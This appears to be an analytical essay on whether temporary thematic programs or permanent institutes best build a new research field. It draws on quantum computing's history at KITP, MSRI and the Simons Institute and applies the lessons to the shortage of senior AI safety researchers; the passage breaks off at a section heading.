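# Temporary research programs or permanent institutes: how to convene a new research field

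## Thematic programs, standing institutes and the forms between them

The people who could form a new research field usually start out scattered across university departments that have little to do with one another. A funder who wants to bring them together can run a *thematic program*, which gathers them in one place for a few months to work on one subject, or found a *standing institute*, an organization with lasting funds and long-term research staff devoted to the field. Some funders do both. The Simons Foundation, a New York charity that supports mathematics and basic science, gave the University of California, Berkeley $60 million in 2012 for the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing, which runs semester programs on changing subjects. Four years later the foundation launched the Flatiron Institute, where it conducts research "in-house" with teams of computational scientists,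 according to its profile on SeaDataNet.

Programs and standing institutes differ in what is permanent, who chooses the topic, who pays the researchers' salaries, and what remains when funding ends.

A thematic program is temporary in nearly every respect and usually lasts a semester. Outside scientists, called *organizers*, propose the subject, choose the participants and run the program once a scientific board has approved it. The established researchers who come keep their jobs elsewhere, and mostly their salaries too. The Simons Laufer Mathematical Sciences Institute in Berkeley (SLMath, until 2022 the Mathematical Sciences Research Institute, or MSRI) reserves its research professorships for tenured and retired professors. A call for applications from SLMath offers them up to $5,700 a month towards local expenses, so their home universities presumably go on paying them. The Kavli Institute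 for Theoretical Physics in Santa Barbara (KITP) has a similar arrangement. Under the rules in its *Housing and Financial Support*, KITP covers lodging and asks visitors to find their own travel money if they can. KITP has since announced the end of all travel grants because of reduced federal support.

The exception is the *research fellow*, usually a recent PhD, whom the host pays. SLMath accepts fellows up to five years after their doctorate, requires them to stay for the entire program and forbids them any other pay while they are there. When the semester ends, fellows and professors leave with papers, unfinished projects and new acquaintances. The host may keep recordings of the talks.

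A standing institute keeps its researchers on staff. They and the director choose the problems and can change them without waiting for an outside board. The institute pays the salaries, so if its funding ends, the jobs end too unless a university takes the staff on. Not every institute fits this definition neatly. Flatiron has its own research teams, but it is closer to several standing institutes under one name because its fields include astrophysics, biology, neuroscience and quantum physics, with a center for computational mathematics to connect them (Simons Foundation, 2026).

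For funders, much of the difference is in how much they have to know in advance. If a program's subject turns out badly, they have lost one semester. Hiring people permanently means committing early to both the subject and the people, before it is clear whether either will work out. But unlike a program, a standing institute can offer a permanent job to someone willing to leave an established field.

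### Permanent hosts for temporary programs

Temporary programs and permanent institutes overlap, because some of the best-known programs take place at permanent organizations. A *host institute* is a permanent venue with a small staff, and its main work is to house a changing series of thematic programs. The Simons Institute, SLMath and KITP are host institutes.

The Simons Institute shows how such an institute comes about. Simons Foundation's *Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing* traces the idea to December 2009, when the foundation asked a group of leading computer scientists to rank their field's needs, and they put a large institute first. Sampath Kannan, who sat on the panel that later picked Berkeley, said that most theorists of computing were "pursuing their research agendas in isolation". SIAM News' *Simons Foundation Launches Three Math Sciences Initiatives* (2010) describes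 a round table, probably the same meeting, where physicists and mathematicians also presented lists of unmet needs. The foundation chose the theory of computing, convened experts to define its scope, and then invited universities to bid. It offered $6 million a year for ten years, with a possible endowment afterwards.

Berkeley won in the spring of 2012. Its contribution included a former chemistry building in the middle of the campus and places for several graduate students. In *Simons Institute Gets Another Decade* (2020), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, a member of the rival Chicago bid credited the institute's success to its collaborative spaces and to the many volunteers who had organized its programs. A host institute that copies this model will get much of its scientific leadership from people it does not employ.

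Richard Karp, the founding director, expected about sixty scientists on campus at any one time, as SIAM News reported in *Berkeley Tops Competition for Simons Institute in Theoretical CS* (2012). Four would be permanent: Karp, the associate director Alistair Sinclair, and two senior scientists still to be hired. The plan also included sixteen research fellows each semester. The two senior scientists would need enough experience and flexibility to mentor others while the subject changed every few months, which is rather different from leading a research group.

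The "permanent" posts were more permanent than the people who held them. Karp stepped down after a five-year term, and Sinclair after two terms. Simons Foundation's *Shafi Goldwasser Appointed Director of the Simons Institute* (2017), which announced Karp's successor, names only one continuing senior scientist, Luca Trevisan, although the plan had two. Trevisan was also a Berkeley professor, and Goldwasser was to become one, so their university posts were probably more durable than their institute posts. The number of visitors grew. The Daily Californian's *A game changer* (2023) reports two programs each semester with about 80 people in each, a figure that probably counts everyone who takes part over the semester, not only those present on a given day.

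KITP has five permanent members, all physics professors in donor-endowed chairs at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The operating budget in KITP's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists programs, conferences, support staff, research fellows, graduate students and help for visitors' families, but no item for the permanent members' salaries. KITP receives some 1,500 visitors a year, but far fewer are there on an ordinary day. An older award abstract from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), copied on Grantome, describes two or three programs at a time with 20 to 25 resident visitors in each, which makes 40 to 75 people.

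SLMath has no permanent faculty. Its research professors come for at least three months, its ordinary members for at least thirty days, and its fellows for one program. On average, 80 researchers are in residence, according to AISES's *Company Profile* of the institute. Visiting research professors mentor the fellows, so a fellow's mentor may leave before the program ends and will not be nearby the following year.

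SLMath has run on this basis since 1982, so a host institute can evidently survive without resident scientists. They are still useful at KITP, where, according to its *About Us*, they guide how programs are devised, selected and run. But they do not form a research staff for any particular field. Their interests typically vary widely, from astrophysics to biophysics, which suits an institute that has to judge proposals from all of physics. After a semester program on a new field, KITP may have only one professor who is interested in it, or none.

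A field also cannot count on returning soon. SLMath's *Scientific Programs* states that, except in extraordinary cases, a subject is the focus of a program at most once in ten years, and that planning generally starts about three years ahead. This is a sensible way for an institute that serves all of mathematics to share out scarce semesters, and SLMath, when it was still called MSRI, described the rotating committee of ten mathematicians that governs its programs as a source of perpetual renewal. But it is a severe limit for somebody trying to build one field, because the field has only a temporary place at the permanent institute.

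Even the host institute lasts only as long as its funders renew it. The NSF holds an open competition for its mathematics institute funding every five years, according to Mathematical Sciences Research Institutes' *About the Institutes*. Seven institutes won awards in the 2025 round. *17 Gauss Way* (2025) reports that SLMath's award was 43 percent below its request, and that from 2027 month-long programs will fill the spring schedule, while the fall will keep two full semester programs. The Simons Institute's founding grant ran for ten years. The foundation had suggested a possible endowment in 2010, but it followed the first grant with a second one instead, promising $35.5 million in 2020 to fund the institute to June 2032.

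### An institute with a closing date

A funder who finds a semester too short and a permanent staff too large a commitment can set up what can be called a *fixed-term institute*, which is devoted to one field and planned from the start to close after about five to ten years. The model is the "emerging-field" institute proposed in *U.S. Research Institutes in the Mathematical Sciences* (1999), a review by a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science. The committee praised the country's existing host institutes and proposed this different kind of organization to sit beside them.

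The committee had in mind fields where mathematics was beginning to prove useful but too few people worked across both disciplines. Its worked example was biomedicine. Mathematicians were already modeling blood flow, the growth of vessels in tumors and the signals that cross nerve cell membranes, but they were scattered across mathematics departments, medical schools, national laboratories and companies. An institute would put mathematicians and biomedical scientists into joint teams for long, concentrated work on basic mathematical questions in biomedicine. Two co-directors would lead it, one from each discipline and both highly regarded in their own fields. It would last perhaps 5 to 10 years, depending on the field. The NSF and its partners would set up several such institutes over time, each with a single focus.

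All this came from disappointment with more than a decade of attempts to connect mathematics to other sciences. The results had been mixed, and the committee thought the most common failing was that a connection had been "either too brief or relatively superficial". Long-term work in one place was supposed to fix both faults.

That diagnosis deserves some weight as the judgment of well-placed observers, but it was not based on measurement. The committee assessed the existing institutes using its members' own experience and replies to a public call for comments. It did not compare short links with long ones, or name a failed attempt that would have succeeded with more time. The longer immersion it wanted was also becoming harder to arrange, according to the same chapter. More and more researchers had working spouses, which made long stays difficult both for young people without a permanent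 post and for senior people on sabbatical, and most of the broad institutes had responded by offering shorter visits.

Timing also matters. The institute's mission was to speed up "already-begun highly promising interactions", not to create a field from nothing. Someone would first have to introduce the two sides, and a thematic program is one way to do that. On this reading, one or two programs would come first, to find out whether the subject holds people's interest. If it does, a fixed-term institute would follow with several years of concentrated work.

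The committee compared its idea with Britain's Interdisciplinary Research Centres, which also brought disciplines together in one place. The British centers had to win industry funding and become self-supporting within ten years. An American emerging-field institute would work on fundamental mathematics and then close. By then, if it succeeded, the field would have enough people to continue in ordinary departments. The committee left the working arrangements to competing bidders, so it did not settle whether the teams would be employees or professors on long leave. This matters because employees would need somewhere to go in year ten, and professors would need departments willing to do without them for most of a decade.

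### Three jobs, and two fields

Three purposes recur in the National Research Council's account of the existing institutes. The first is *collaboration*, getting researchers to do work together that they would otherwise have done apart or not at all. In the mid-1980s MSRI deliberately ran two programs side by side. Vaughan Jones, who worked on operator algebras, met specialists in low-dimensional topology there, which led to a new way of telling knots apart and contributed to his Fields Medal.

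*Recruitment* means bringing people into the field and keeping them. It includes training newcomers and *conversion*, the lasting move of an established researcher from another field. *Agenda-setting* means reaching some shared view of which problems deserve effort. A successful program can spread that view well beyond its participants by conveying, in the National Research Council's words, "what is difficult, what is key, and what is exciting".

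A form may do one of these well and another badly. A program of a few weeks can start a collaboration, but it will not pay the salary of a researcher who moves into the field. Success at any of them is hard to establish. The council's committee credited the Institute for Mathematics and Its Applications, another American host, with helping the community of mathematicians in materials science grow to more than five times its size in ten years. The committee did not estimate the *counterfactual*, which is how much of that growth would have happened without the institute.

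The history of quantum computing is a way to check these claims. Quantum computers use quantum states of matter to solve some problems far faster than ordinary machines can. The field began, in part at a KITP program in 1995, with theory about machines that nobody had yet built. It is a useful precedent for AI safety, which is research on keeping AI systems, including ones more capable than today's, from causing serious harm. AI safety also draws on several disciplines and began with theory about machines that didn't yet exist, although its researchers also have to deal with systems already in wide use.

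| Form | What is permanent | Who chooses the topic | Who pays the researchers | What remains when the money stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thematic program | Nothing; it usually lasts a semester | Outside organizers, with a board's approval | Home universities; the host pays research fellows | Papers, contacts, joint projects |
| Host institute | The venue and a small staff | A scientific board, afresh for each program | Mostly home universities; any resident scientists usually hold university posts | A building, recorded talks, a network of past visitors |
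| Fixed-term institute | One subject, for about 5 to 10 years | The founding competition sets the field; the co-directors lead the work | Left open in the 1999 proposal | People trained in two disciplines, if departments hire them |
| Standing institute | The staff and the subject | The director and staff | The institute | Whatever posts a university takes over |

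## Working out what kind of senior researchers AI safety lacks

A funder who wants to relieve AI safety's shortage of senior researchers first has to find out whether suitable people already work in other fields or still have to be trained. Senior posts stay empty in either case, so the funder can't tell from vacancies alone. Inviting researchers from other fields for a semester may bring some of them in, but training new ones takes years and requires places that will employ and supervise juniors for that long.

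A *senior researcher* here is someone who can choose worthwhile problems without guidance and supervise others. The shortage is hard to escape because having few senior researchers limits the field's *supervision capacity*, the number of junior researchers they can train well at one time.

### What employers report

MATS Research runs fellowships for people entering AI safety. In the fourth quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS held 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders at AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies. The interviewees described many talented juniors trying to enter the field, and organizations that could not take them on even when they had the money. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few people before the quality of the mentoring drops.

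So the organizations hire people who need almost no supervision, most of whom are already senior. This saves senior researchers time this year, but it also removes the jobs in which juniors would have become senior.

A bad hire uses up scarce supervision, so employers are wary of candidates they can't judge. They most trust their own experience of working with a candidate, or an endorsement from a respected colleague who has worked with them. They give little weight to ordinary academic references, since "every professor says their students are brilliant". This is a particular problem for outsiders. A statistician with a distinguished career may know nobody in AI safety who can vouch for her. Some of the shortage employers perceive may therefore come from suitable candidates lacking references that employers trust.

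MATS picked the organizations for the study from its own picture of the field, and one person did all the interviews and analysis. Fewer interviews covered governance than technical work. MATS calls the result a synthesis of impressions, and the study does not measure how many posts are unfilled or how many juniors a typical senior supervises. MATS also has a stake in the subject, and the study ends with an appeal for donations. But the main finding is awkward for an organization that trains juniors, because it implies that training more of them will achieve little unless someone can supervise them afterwards. That makes the bottleneck fairly believable, though its size remains unknown.

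Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI in 2022 and founded METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has the same complaint. According to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), which relays a Business Insider interview, Barnes wants METR to be many times larger and can raise the money, but cannot find the people. METR had 35 staff and was offering salaries of up to $503,000. Salaries that high should attract at least some qualified people who work elsewhere, so METR's difficulty is evidence that few exist, though weak evidence, because AI companies can presumably match the offer.

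*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of posts and documents on hiring in the field, also concludes that senior researchers are scarce, and adds that research managers, who oversee other people's projects, seem particularly hard to find. The review is weaker confirmation than it appears, because its author, who had been in the field for four months, warns that everything outside the section on grantmaking leans heavily on MATS and on Ryan Kidd, who also guided the interview study. Research by BlueDot, a training organization, supports the same conclusion, but most of the public case for a shortage of senior researchers still comes from MATS.

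### The size of the field

Nobody has a reliable count of AI safety's senior researchers, or even of its total staff, in 2026. The best recent estimate, from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, is that in September 2025 the field had about 600 full-time equivalents in technical research and 500 in other work such as policy and advocacy. The same author's figures for 2022 were 300 and 100. A curve fitted to the data since 2010 shows the technical side growing by 21 percent a year.

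These numbers are rough. The author found organizations with an AI search tool, checked their websites and guessed how many of their people worked on safety. Apart Research appears twice in the table, once with 10 people and once with 40. A reader who worked at a Cambridge research center listed with 25 people thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. Another reader expected undercounting to be the bigger problem, since many academics work on safety without belonging to a self-described safety organization.

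Estimates differ most for the AI companies. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, judged that the people working on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives the count behind that estimate, about 373 people out of more than 11,000 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Roughly 200 of them were at OpenAI, where the growth analysis had found 25. Six months of hiring can't explain that gap, so the two counts must define safety work differently. Neither count separates senior staff from junior staff.

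Many people are trying to enter the field. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026, about twice the number of staff counted in the growth analysis. Many of these fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. Not all the fellows will stay, but the field is unlikely to be short of beginners.

### The case that generalists are scarcer

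Some field-builders (people who run fellowships, shared offices and career services) think the emphasis on researchers is a mistake. They say the scarcest people are generalists who can manage a program, run an organization or found one. They argue that AI safety already has more good ideas than people to carry them out, so an extra researcher now adds less than before, except perhaps one of the very strongest.

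Employers' experience gives this some support. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, operations jobs are among the hardest to fill. Openings for generalists seem to attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. For senior posts, employers want people who are both experienced and committed to the mission, but they mostly find committed juniors or experienced people who lack that commitment. Without a good head of operations, an organization may be unable to hire several researchers it otherwise could. Much of this is anecdotal, though, and the review found no solid evidence that the field has too few founders.

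A field can be short of both generalists and senior researchers. An extra junior researcher will add little if nobody has time to supervise them, so a shortage of senior researchers would itself lead to low returns from new researchers. Some generalists also add to supervision capacity directly. A research manager can keep a junior researcher's project moving and give feedback on it without being a great researcher, which leaves the senior researcher free for the decisions that need research judgment.

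The objection matters to a funder choosing between a temporary program and a permanent institute, because a new institute would have to find a director, an operations head and program managers among the people the field-builders say are so scarce. A semester program at an existing institute can borrow the host's staff.

### What automation may do to demand

Employers expect AI to change which researchers they need. Some teams at the companies that build the most capable AI models told MATS that their work processes had "completely changed" in three years. AI agents now write entire software features for them. Experienced engineers get more out of these agents because they notice badly designed code and can correct it, whereas juniors often accept it and someone has to rewrite it later.

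The organizations MATS interviewed therefore expect to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. They expect to place more value on strategic judgment and on *research taste*, the ability to spot promising directions and scope a project without constant guidance. MATS distinguishes "Iterators", who run experiments quickly on an established agenda, from "Connectors", who create new lines of research. Employers now mainly want Iterators, but most of the technical organizations thought Connectors would become more valuable within two years.

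It is hard to know how far to trust these forecasts. A reader who asked how well MATS's 2024 report on the same subject had held up was told that nobody had specifically checked, although the broad categories still seemed sound. Half of the two-year period has already passed.

If the employers are right, automation could also make it harder for the field to train senior researchers. Juniors have often contributed by implementing other people's ideas while they learned to come up with good ones of their own. Once AI implements most ideas, juniors would still take up seniors' time but contribute less in the short run. Each organization would then have a reason to leave the training to others. An institute with money set aside for training would be under less pressure to do so.

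### Four shortages that look alike

The shortage of senior researchers that employers describe could have any of four causes, or a mixture of them. A funder can tell these causes apart by looking at what senior and junior researchers do when given an opportunity.

The capable seniors may exist but work in other fields. If so, some established researchers in statistics, computer security or physics should accept an offer of a paid visit, and some should still be working on a safety problem a year later. The number who apply for ordinary jobs is a poor guide, because employers who rely on references will reject many of them, and others will expect this and never apply. Anthropic offers a paid residency of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders, according to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026). A thematic program could make a similar offer on behalf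 of the whole field, and its organizers could then act as references for the visitors.

The seniors may also be in AI safety already, but too scattered for the juniors who need them. More than half of the 70 technical organizations in the growth analysis had five people or fewer. MATS also heard of larger organizations that had the capacity to grow but were held back by internal limits on headcount. If scattering is the main trouble, a survey should find seniors who would gladly take another junior and, elsewhere, juniors who have funding but no supervisor. It might also find groups that have spent months on the same problem without knowing about each other. This is probably the easiest shortage to relieve, because people who ought to be working together can meet by spending a few months in one building. But some small organizations already share offices, so being small doesn't always mean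 being isolated.

Many senior researchers may work at AI companies and be unable to leave easily or teach outsiders. The growth analysis puts about a tenth of the field at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The share is over a quarter if Olson's count for the companies replaces the analysis's own. Some of what these people know is also hard to pass on. To build a safety measure into a commercial model, engineers must reduce harmful outputs without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. MATS concluded that nobody can study this work outside the frontier companies, which fill such posts largely from their own engineering staff.

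The sign of this shortage is that researchers who would like to spend a semester away or supervise a student decline because their employer won't give them leave or let them discuss the work. Offering a higher salary might not help. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, writes that many safety researchers feel their companies are trapped in a race, and that if they stopped, less conscientious people would take their place. Researchers who believe this have a reason to stay that isn't about money. Some do leave, including Benton, who was moving to METR to work on independent checks of the companies. Such a move doesn't add anyone to the field, but it may put an experienced person where outsiders can learn from them.

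Finally, the seniors may not exist yet. According to the growth analysis, the technical field had only about 300 people in 2022, so at most about 300 of today's technical researchers have been in it for over four years. Some researchers arrived with long experience from elsewhere, but many of the seniors employers want may still be juniors who are learning. It would be evidence for this if posts stayed empty after employers had approached every plausible person inside and outside the field, and if few of the people who entered four or five years ago were leading projects. Researchers' independence also takes time to judge, and interviewees told MATS that a three-month fellowship is often too short to distinguish a truly independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision.

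The published evidence leans towards a shortage of training, probably made worse by the number of experienced people inside the companies. This reading is tentative because MATS asked employers whom they lacked, not where such people might be. The field is small enough for a funder to survey every senior researcher about how many juniors they supervise, how many more they would take and what stops them. The funder could also ask hiring managers to name people in other fields whom they would hire, and someone could then approach those people. This would cost very little compared with an institute.

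### How fast a pool of seniors can grow

The number of juniors that senior researchers can supervise affects how fast a field grows, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose there are 100 senior researchers and each supervises three juniors, so 300 juniors are in training. Training takes five years, so 60 juniors finish each year. One in five becomes senior, which adds 12 seniors a year. If 5 percent of the existing seniors leave each year, the field loses 5 and has a net gain of 7.

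In general, with *S* seniors, *k* juniors for each senior, *T* years of training, a share *p* of juniors who become senior and a share *a* of seniors who leave each year:

net yearly gain = S × (k × p ÷ T − a) = 100 × (3 × 0.2 ÷ 5 − 0.05) = 7

Suppose that a thematic program persuades 15 established outsiders to move into AI safety permanently. The field gains 22 seniors that year instead of the usual 7, so the program adds about two years of ordinary growth. If each convert takes on three juniors at once, those 45 juniors finish five years later and supply another 9 seniors. But the converts arrive only once unless somebody repeats the program.

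Halving or doubling one assumption at a time gives the following net gains in a year without converts. Each figure would be 15 higher in the year of the program.

| Assumption | Starting value | Net gain if halved | Net gain if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juniors per senior | 3 | 1 | 19 |
| Share of juniors who become senior | 1 in 5 | 1 | 19 |
| Years of training | 5 | 19 | 1 |
| Seniors who leave each year | 5 percent | 9.5 | 2 |

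The result is equally sensitive to each of the three assumptions about training, and less sensitive to the one about departures. In practice, the share of juniors who become senior probably matters most, because it could be very different from the assumed one in five without anybody knowing. If it were one in twelve, the 60 juniors who finish each year would produce 5 seniors, just enough to replace those who leave, and the pool would stop growing however many fellows applied. MATS reports that 80 percent of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, but that figure does not show how many can now run their own projects and supervise others.

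Giving each senior more juniors may not increase the number who become senior. With four juniors per senior, 80 finish every year, but if thinner supervision lowers the share who become senior from 20 percent to 15, the field still gains only 12 senior researchers a year. A research manager who takes over part of the work might prevent that drop, so hiring generalists for this role could produce more senior researchers.

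The figure of 15 converts is just as uncertain. If ten of them return to their old fields, the gain in that year is 12 instead of 22. A funder judging a program therefore needs to know how many participants are still in the field some years later, which is much more informative than how many took part or said they were interested.

These options also differ in how quickly they work. A junior who starts a five-year training in 2027 becomes senior in 2032, by which time employers expect AI to have taken over much of the work that juniors now do. A convert becomes a senior in the new field once they know it well enough to supervise. Persuading a senior to stay works faster still. If none of the 100 left, the field would gain 12 seniors a year instead of 7, starting in the first year.

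## Running a semester program: the quantum computing programs at Berkeley and Santa Barbara

A program can give a field new senior researchers only if established people agree to come, stay long enough to begin something new, and continue it at home. Organizers settle much of this a year or more before anyone arrives, when they decide whom to invite and for how long. The physicists and computer scientists who built the field of quantum computing repeatedly took part in such programs, at KITP in Santa Barbara and at MSRI and the Simons Institute in Berkeley. They left enough dated papers for us to check some of the results.

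### From proposal to guest list

Every year KITP asks about 6,000 scientists, most of them physicists, to suggest subjects for programs. Its Advisory Board narrows the suggestions, sometimes merging two or rewriting one, and meets once a year to choose programs for the next year or two. Board members serve three-year terms and work in different parts of physics, so a subject that nobody on the board cares about this year may have an advocate later. KITP wants proposers to explain why their program should run soon, for instance because a new telescope will need theorists to make the best use of it. The director also looks for ideas in communities that have never had a program, which helps a new field, since its members may not be among the 6,000.

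The Simons Institute invites proposals through an open call. *Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing is accepting new proposals* (Kannan, 2026) gives a deadline of 15 June 2026 for programs in the fall of 2027 or later, so the earliest programs would begin about fourteen months after the deadline. Proposers can ask the institute's leaders for an early opinion on the topic. They may propose a semester, a whole year, a summer "cluster" or, for the first time in 2026, a short intensive program during an ordinary semester.

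KITP chooses the organizers along with the subject, and it wants recognized leaders because "Good organizers attract good participants". The organizers contact up to 100 possible participants to find out whether enough of them would come throughout the program. In *Propose a Program*, SLMath asks proposers to name likely senior participants and to plan for research fellows to have access to those who stay a long time. The Simons Center for Geometry and Physics, a host institute at Stony Brook University in New York, also wants the community to have a minimum size, according to its *Call for Proposals*. This requirement guards against half-empty programs, but it puts researchers in a young field at a disadvantage when they want a program precisely because their field is small.

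KITP announces its programs one to two years ahead. It usually accepts 50 to 70 percent of applicants, but only about a third for the more selective programs. At the Simons Center for Geometry and Physics in Stony Brook, the first invitations go out nine months before a program starts, and the organizers themselves follow up with people who don't answer (*Program Organizer Information*). The Simons Institute recruits its research fellows on a similar schedule. Kannan (2024) announced that applications for the fall 2025 programs would open in mid-November 2024. Professors who have to arrange leave from teaching, and perhaps schools for their children, probably need all of that time.

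### The semester itself

Participants from different disciplines first have to learn one another's terms, so programs tend to open with tutorials. The Simons Institute calls its opening week a boot camp. MSRI's *Quantum Computation* gives the schedule of a program that began on 12 August 2002, with an introductory workshop two weeks later and then four specialized workshops at intervals of two to six weeks. Workshops filled about five of the nineteen weeks, and participants had the rest mostly for their own work.

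KITP's schedule was light too. For its 2001 quantum information program, KITP lists 46 talks by 36 people from mid-August to mid-December, not counting a conference week. That is about three a week, though there were only two talks in the first two weeks. KITP thinks that speakers at ordinary conferences mostly advertise finished work and that people exchange ideas in the hallways, so it asks its own conference speakers to talk less and take questions as they go.

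Most KITP programs include a four- or five-day conference for people who can't stay longer, especially experimentalists who have to be in their laboratories. KITP estimates that such a conference costs a third of what it would cost on its own.

The last step is a reunion, usually about a year after the program, when the Simons Institute invites participants back for a few days. This gives unfinished collaborations a deadline.

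How much of this a visitor experiences depends on how long they stay. When KITP had about 1,000 participants a year, fewer than it has now, they spent a total of 23,500 days there annually, an average of 64 people per day. The average visit to a program lasted 36 days. The Simons Institute's figure of about 80 people per program doesn't show how long they stayed.

Thirty-six days is only a quarter of a long program. KITP's first quantum computing program ran for 145 days. If two people each came for 36 of those days and chose their dates independently, the chance that they would overlap at all is

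1 − ((145 − 2 × 36) ÷ (145 − 36))² = 1 − (73 ÷ 109)² ≈ 0.55

So almost half of all pairs would never meet. In practice, visits cluster around conferences, and organizers can ask people who should work together to come at the same time. But if everyone picks their own dates, far fewer participants may meet than the program's list suggests.

### A field that started with short meetings

Researchers in quantum computing have met at a long series of programs. The main ones, with the workshop that preceded them, were these:

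| When | Host | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| August 1994 | NIST, Maryland | Quantum Computing and Communication (workshop) |
| July to December 1996 | KITP | Quantum Computers and Quantum Coherence |
| August to December 2001 | KITP | Quantum Information: Entanglement, Decoherence and Chaos |
| August to December 2002 | MSRI | Quantum Computation |
| 2009 | KITP | Quantum Information Science |
| Spring 2014 | Simons Institute | Quantum Hamiltonian Complexity |
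| Summer 2018 | Simons Institute | Challenges in Quantum Computation |
| Spring 2020 | Simons Institute | The Quantum Wave in Computing |
| Spring 2024 | Simons Institute | Quantum Algorithms, Complexity, and Fault Tolerance |
| May 2026 | KITP | Beyond Gate-Based Quantum Computing (conference within a program) |

A quantum computer stores information in *qubits*, two-level quantum systems that can be in a combination of 0 and 1. By 1993 theorists knew of contrived problems on which such a machine would beat an ordinary computer. Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Labs, wanted to find a real problem. In *The Early Days of Quantum Computation*, Shor (2022) recalls getting the decisive hint from a paper by Daniel Simon. Shor was on the conference committee that rejected the paper, and had argued for it. In April 1994 he found a fast quantum method for calculating discrete logarithms. A few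 days after presenting it to colleagues, he also had one for factoring, or splitting a large number into primes. Much of modern cryptography depended on these problems being hard.

News of Shor's algorithm spread without help from any institute. Shor gave the first talk on a Tuesday, and by the weekend Umesh Vazirani had heard a rumor and called him. Within about a month, Shor had presented the algorithm at Cornell and Vazirani had presented it at a conference in Santa Fe.

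Charles Clark, a physicist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, organized a workshop in Gaithersburg, Maryland, in August 1994, four months after Shor's discovery. Physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists came from universities, companies, national laboratories and the intelligence agencies. NIST points out that three participants, Artur Ekert, Ignacio Cirac and Andrew Yao, went on to lead research institutes in Singapore, Germany and China. This is weak evidence for the workshop's influence, since Ekert had already introduced a form of quantum cryptography in 1991 and Yao was already a professor at Princeton.

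Ekert also spoke that summer at an atomic physics conference in Boulder, Colorado (in July according to NIST, in August according to Shor), and that talk has a better claim. It inspired Cirac and Peter Zoller, who became, in Cirac's words, "obsessed with the problem of how to build a quantum computer". They proposed building one from a row of trapped ions controlled by lasers. David Wineland's group at NIST in Boulder already trapped ions to make atomic clocks, and realized it had the equipment to try this. In December 1995 Wineland and Chris Monroe announced the first logic gate that worked on individual qubits.

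It took about a year and a half to get from a lecture to a proposal to an experiment, without a semester program. The work went quickly because the experimenters already had the apparatus and only lacked a reason to use it this way. A talk is less likely to be enough when people first have to learn each other's methods.

### Santa Barbara in 1996

KITP, then called the Institute for Theoretical Physics, ran its program on quantum computers from 29 July to 20 December 1996, according to KITP's *Past Programs*. By then the main worry was errors. Qubits easily lose their state through contact with their surroundings, a process called *decoherence*. Without error correction, a computation of a billion steps would need each step to be accurate to about one part in a billion, which experimental physicists thought impossible. Shor and others had since found codes that could correct errors in qubits,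 but the parts doing the correcting would also be faulty.

The clearest product of the program is a design for a quantum computer. In *Quantum Computation with Quantum Dots*, Loss and DiVincenzo suggested using the spin of a single electron as the qubit, with the electron held in a quantum dot, a tiny region of semiconductor. A voltage raises or lowers the barrier between two neighboring dots. While the barrier is low, the spins interact, and after a certain time they have exchanged states. Stopping halfway gives an operation called the square root of swap, which is enough to carry out any quantum computation when combined with rotations of single spins. Loss and DiVincenzo acknowledged that the accuracy they thought realistic was far below what theorists wanted.

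In their paper, Daniel Loss and David DiVincenzo both gave Santa Barbara as their first address, before the University of Basel for Loss and IBM for DiVincenzo. They cited DiVincenzo's earlier papers on quantum computing, but the only earlier work by Loss they cited was a 1989 paper on spins, so Loss seems to have been new to the subject. He lectured on spin qubits at KITP in 2001 and helped to coordinate its program in 2009, so his may well have been a lasting conversion to the field. He might have taken up quantum computing anyway, but being in the same building gave a physicist from Switzerland and one from New York a much better chance of working out the paper's ideas together.

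Miquel, Paz and Zurek (1996), in *Quantum computation with phase drift errors*, thanked the institute, where they completed the work. They simulated a quantum computer of 18 trapped ions that factored 15 with about 15,000 laser pulses. Random errors of 5 percent in the pulses destroyed the answer, while errors of about 1 percent or less did little harm. Repeatedly checking the qubits whose correct state they knew in advance helped only slightly, raising a measure of accuracy from 0.64 to 0.67 in one test. The program seems to have given an existing team time to finish its work, since all three had already published together earlier that year.

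The program's part in a third result is much smaller than the address on it suggests. Knill, Laflamme and Zurek (1996), in *Accuracy Threshold for Quantum Computation*, showed that a quantum computation of any length is possible if the error in each operation is below a fixed threshold. Their method encodes each qubit in a block of several qubits, then encodes each of those in a further block, and so on. An encoded operation fails only if at least two of its parts fail. If each part fails with probability *p*, and there are *f* pairs of parts whose joint failure would matter, then

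chance that the encoded operation fails ≤ *f* × *p*²

This is smaller than *p* as long as *p* is below 1 ÷ *f*. In the simplest case in the follow-up paper *Resilient Quantum Computation*, *f* is at most 337,195, so the threshold is about 3 in a million. Parts that fail once in a million operations would give an encoded failure rate of about 1 in 3 million. A second layer of encoding would lower it to 1 in 26 million, and a third to 1 in 2 billion.

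The manuscript by Knill and colleagues is dated May 1996, two months before the program opened, and was revised in October. The Santa Barbara program may have helped with the revision, but the main idea predates it. Alexei Kitaev found a threshold independently, as did Dorit Aharonov and Michael Ben-Or, so the field would have had the result that year or soon afterwards without any program.

The program closed with a conference on 15–18 December (DiVincenzo 1998, *Proceedings of the ITP Conference on Quantum Coherence and Decoherence*). In *Quantum Gates and Circuits*, DiVincenzo joked that despite the conference's title, many of the papers were about quantum computation and apparently had nothing to do with coherence. The conference also let opponents answer the optimists in person. The physicist Serge Haroche argued that a single error can ruin a state shared by many qubits, and that error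 correction adds so many qubits and operations that it creates new chances for error. Rolf Landauer of IBM was also skeptical. John Preskill, a theorist at the California Institute of Technology, replied to several of these objections one by one in a panel paper.

### Testing KITP's claim

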